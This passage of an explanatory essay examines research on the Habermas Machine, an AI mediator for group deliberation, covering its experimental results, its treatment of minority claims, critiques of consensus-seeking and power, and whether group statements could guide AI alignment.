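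Participants' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the shares for and against a position, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but it didn't change among 372 people who only read one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

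The researchers tested how much weight minorities received, which is especially relevant here because justice claims often come from a minority. Using software that turns text into numbers, they placed each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated how far the minority's opinions pulled the statement towards their side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight in the initial statements was 0.29, matching their share, and rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

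This is good evidence that the system didn't simply side with the majority. But the measure captures only which way a statement leans, not which claims it contains. A sentence recognising tenants' difficulties might move a statement towards their side without saying that anyone owes them anything. When 155 outside raters judged the statements, they found the machine's clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but no better at including the minority view.

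### A citizens' assembly on wages, prisons and asylum

For a final test, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people representative of the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. (Most of the study's 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes them all as a representative sample.) The assembly met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. The table shows the share of participants who held a position before and after.

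| Position | Before | After | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weak |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weak |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weak |
| Oppose free childcare for all from birth | 33% | 41% | Not significant |

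Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts, though these analyses were exploratory.

Several of these positions concern what people are owed, and they remained political positions throughout the study. Participants said before and after the discussion whether the minimum wage should rise, whereas Moral Graph Elicitation might have turned support for a higher minimum wage into a card about noticing when workers are struggling. However, the percentages come from survey questions that the researchers wrote, so they don't show whether the group statements kept people's reasons.

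The assembly also left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which includes a fact sheet on the system, notes that the system doesn't inform participants and that other systems would have to do that. This is a weakness if people take their positions from a party, since the system accepts those positions just as it accepts convictions, and information about a policy can weaken the party's influence.

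### Two opinions followed to the end

Bakker and colleagues printed one example chosen at random from statements on divisive questions. It drew on three people's opinions about whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The first participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution, wastes fuel and kills people. The third was mostly happy with the limits and approved of the reduced ones near schools and parks.

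The resulting statement begins, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It calls for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, and for more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

The statement includes no lower limits, although two of the three participants had asked for them somewhere. The second participant wanted a rule that binds every driver, but the statement proposes educating drivers instead. It also omits road deaths, the reason closest to a claim about what drivers owe other people. Nobody in this group asserted a right, so the example is only a partial test of how the system handles justice claims. But it shows that a system can collect a political demand in the participant's own words and still turn it into something else when drafting the result.

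The 2022 version had no round of critiques. In the later version, the first participant could have objected that the statement left out the 30 mph limit, and the revised draft might have restored it.

A session on compulsory voting comes closer to a dispute about rights, because it concerns whether the state may fine citizens who don't vote. *habermas machine*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, describes the session, drawing on the supplement to the 2024 paper. The winning statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government encourage voting without coercion, which no participant had suggested. The revision changed only minor details, and four of the five participants ended up opposed to fines.

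The claim that the state may not fine non-voters therefore remained in the statement, which addressed it to the government. The participant who still disagreed at the end did not take part in the critique round, so the session doesn't show how much a dissenter could have changed. DeepMind has published its questions and the participants' responses, so outsiders could trace many more claims this way, including those about the minimum wage.

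Some claims never reach a first draft because the researchers choose the questions. For the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues had a language model generate 3,500 questions, checked each by hand, and kept 2,922. The questions they removed included those likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, particularly where a discussion might affect groups with protected characteristics such as disability, race, religion or sexual orientation. This is a sensible way to spare participants abuse in an experiment, but in a real consultation it would exclude many disputes about minority rights before discussion began.

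### Agreement, decisions and power

A group can agree on a statement because it is a good compromise or because it is too vague to offend anyone. Either could explain why, in the 2022 study, at least one draft won every participant's support on 40.8% of the questions that had divided the group.

There is some evidence that the model's statements weren't just platitudes that would please any group. Bakker and colleagues sometimes withheld a participant's opinion from the model without telling anyone. Those participants agreed less with the resulting statement, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same. But the groups in this test had at most five people. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland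 statements that say little of substance".

Researchers could check for vagueness by asking people who endorsed a statement what they think it requires. If a tenant and a landlord both endorse "housing should be secure", but only the tenant thinks it rules out an eviction in January, they haven't agreed about evictions.

Critics also object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the autonomy of people who reason with one another, and that Habermas didn't want deliberation organised around consensus. Participants in the Habermas Machine can't question one another's reasons. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise holds that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

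Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground needn't mean a single shared view. It can be a set of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a discussion without deeply believing them, or a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They see the system's output as a proposal that participants can reject, and as preparation for a vote or negotiation. This answers the complaint that a group statement is not a decision, as long as nobody treats the statement as one. Bakker and colleagues had already warned that someone might present a consensus as unanimous, or use it to justify an otherwise unwarranted action.

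The complaint about power is harder to answer. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that presenting technology as the solution to democracy's problems reinforces depoliticisation. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández) examines the idea of democracy built into the system, including through its training data and its method of combining opinions. Whoever chooses the data and the method has influence that no participant has. The 2026 paper leaves open who should train and run such a system.

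Tessler and colleagues can fairly say that existing consultations favour groups with more time and better organisation, and that a cheap, quick process could let others be heard. But nobody has to act on the result. A landlord and a tenant have equal votes on the statement, and the landlord is free to ignore it afterwards. The recommendations of many citizens' assemblies aren't binding either.

The evidence hasn't changed much since 2024. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the main experiments. In the 2026 paper, it is still an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, rather than misstate their opinions to sway the result. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was involved, especially if they were already sceptical of AI, though the participants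 weren't shown any AI output.

Tessler and colleagues cite early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, which users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion takes more time than most people have. People's claims would then pass through another model.

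### Using group statements to train a model

A statement that Britain should raise the minimum wage doesn't specify how a chatbot should advise a café owner about pay. A model trained simply to endorse the statement would promote one side of a political dispute. To get a usable alignment target, developers would have to ask groups how the model should behave, for example whether it should help a landlord evict a family in winter.

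Group statements fit more naturally where a system is used to decide who gets what. Tessler and colleagues begin their 2026 paper with such a case, which didn't involve the Habermas Machine. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys took into account how long patients had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. People objected that this might be unfair to the elderly or some demographic groups and might neglect medical urgency. Experts, patients and advocates produced a new algorithm after public consultations, and it weighs ten variables. The change took 20 years, but it came from claims about fair treatment that nobody had first turned into personal values.

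A target for a widely used model would also need far larger groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further steps. This is easier to inspect than one large summary, but it could hide the views of a minority spread across the tables. Suppose each table has one disabled member who asks for step-free access to public buildings. If every table's statement omits the request, it won't reach the next step, even though 100 people made it.

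Developers could reduce this risk by keeping dissenting claims alongside each statement, or by using more than one statement. *Habermolt* describes work by Fish and colleagues (2025) on choosing a set of statements that represents people's opinions proportionally. Developers would also have to check that the second model predicts everyone's rankings equally well. Tessler and colleagues warn that it may misinterpret people who don't write standard English, which would weaken those people's votes without anyone noticing.

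Nobody seems to have trained a model on the Habermas Machine's statements, and training isn't among the uses its designers propose. The nearest attempt is a small model that Anthropic trained on principles the public had voted for. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, review ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design public participation in AI. They find that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

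The Habermas Machine and Moral Graph Elicitation may be compatible. Michiel Bakker and Michael Henry Tessler, who led the 2024 paper on the Habermas Machine, also worked with Edelman and colleagues on *Full-Stack Alignment*, which defends structured models of values. However, *Full-Stack Alignment* criticises free text for mixing values with other signals and for lacking the structure that reliable moral reasoning needs. That criticism would also apply to the Habermas Machine's group statements, which are free text.

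But Edelman and colleagues also worry that collective goals go unexpressed. In their example, political pressure keeps debates about schools focused on test scores, so nobody mentions the goal of educating creative or well-rounded citizens. A group statement can include such a goal, while the Moral Graph Elicitation interview is supposed to remove it. Developers could therefore use values cards for advice about a person's own choices, and group statements, with the dissent attached, for questions about what people owe one another.
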